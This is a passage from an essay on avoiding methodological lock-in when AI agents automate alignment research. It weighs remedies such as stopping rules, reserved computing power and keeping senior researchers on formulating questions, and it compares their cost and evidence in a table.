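The main objection to stopping rules is that they can end work on the methods that lock-in threatens. Mabrok argues that funders already demand signs of progress too often, and that radical work needs long, stable support. Taha spent years studying the history and philosophy of mechanics, without publishing from that work, before having the key idea. Bourlard gave a similar warning about speech recognition, where new approaches increased error rates at first.

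Frequent reviews can end even a sound project by chance. If such a project has a 10% risk of failing each review, it has a 43% chance of surviving eight reviews, compared with 81% for two.

Established methods should be judged by stricter rules than new ones. RLHF and SAEs have had years of work, so it is informative if they fail to beat a simple rival. A new method should get a fixed amount of labour before it is compared with an established one, and the comparison should account for how fast the new method is improving. This is less even-handed than using one rule for every method, but established methods have already had more work put into them.

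### Keeping people on the questions

The last remedy is to have experienced people decide what agents should work on. In March 2026 Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divided alignment research into four kinds:

- carrying out a specified task, such as training an SAE with given settings
- open-ended work within a field, such as designing a test for sycophancy
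- formulation, which turns a vague worry into a precise question
- strategic judgement about which directions are worth pursuing

Africa expected AI to take over nearly all of the first kind within six to 12 months, but thought formulation would be much slower to automate. AI can suggest 20 ways to define deceptive alignment, but someone has to recognise which one captures the worry. Africa guessed that such help might double the speed of formulation and expected no larger change within 18 months.

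If this is right, people's time shifts towards formulation very quickly. Suppose a project used to be 70% execution and 30% formulation. If execution takes no time and formulation goes twice as fast, the project takes 15% as long as before, and all of that time is formulation. Africa therefore wants funders to stop paying for people who mainly implement things and instead pay for senior researchers with good judgement and for the tools they need.

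*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical from conceptual research, much as Carlsmith does, and counts working out the goal and how to measure it as conceptual. Agents that are good only at empirical research can therefore make fast progress towards a badly chosen goal. Senior researchers could catch such a mistake, which addresses premise 3 and the part of premise 4 about noticing that a switch is needed.

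Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formulation thin and relies mostly on conversations with researchers and the state of current projects. Three of the five agendas Africa considered had not found the right precise questions. Africa also acknowledges that a breakthrough in checking alignment claims could suddenly make formulation easier to automate.

A more serious objection is that senior researchers may be the people most attached to the old methods. In the biomedical subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, outsiders stayed away while an eminent scientist was alive. A company could make lock-in worse by letting the inventors of its current methods choose every research problem. It would do better to include critics of those methods or people from other fields, as AISI does when it chooses projects. Funders should also be careful about ending support for implementation, because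 many researchers develop their judgement by running experiments.

### Cost and evidence

The ranks below run from 1, for the option that takes the fewest resources or is best supported, to 6. They are rough judgements, and choosing different projects could change the order.

| Remedy | Premises it weakens | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score results | 1 | 4: months of work on tests | 1: several fields switched after fair tests |
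| Keep agents apart | 3 | 2: instructions and extra model calls | 2: experiments with mixed results |
| Write up other agendas | 1 and 2 | 3: researchers' time | 3: a few cases in which agents used older ideas |
| Reserve computing power | 4 | 6: a tenth of the budget, for example | 4: arithmetic, and methods that started slowly |
| Keep senior people on formulation | 3 and 4 | 5: scarce and expensive staff | 5: expert opinion |
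| Set stopping rules | 3 and 4 | 1: a few hours per project | 6: argument only |

Outcome tests should probably get funding first, even though three of the other remedies are cheaper. A company cannot tell whether its reserve for alternative methods has produced a better one without a test that can score both the new method and the established one. A stopping rule needs the same kind of test. Assigned directions and stopping rules for established methods cost so little that weak evidence justifies trying them. A 10% reserve is harder to justify on arithmetic alone, but a company could start with 5% and increase it if the alternatives improved faster than its main methods.
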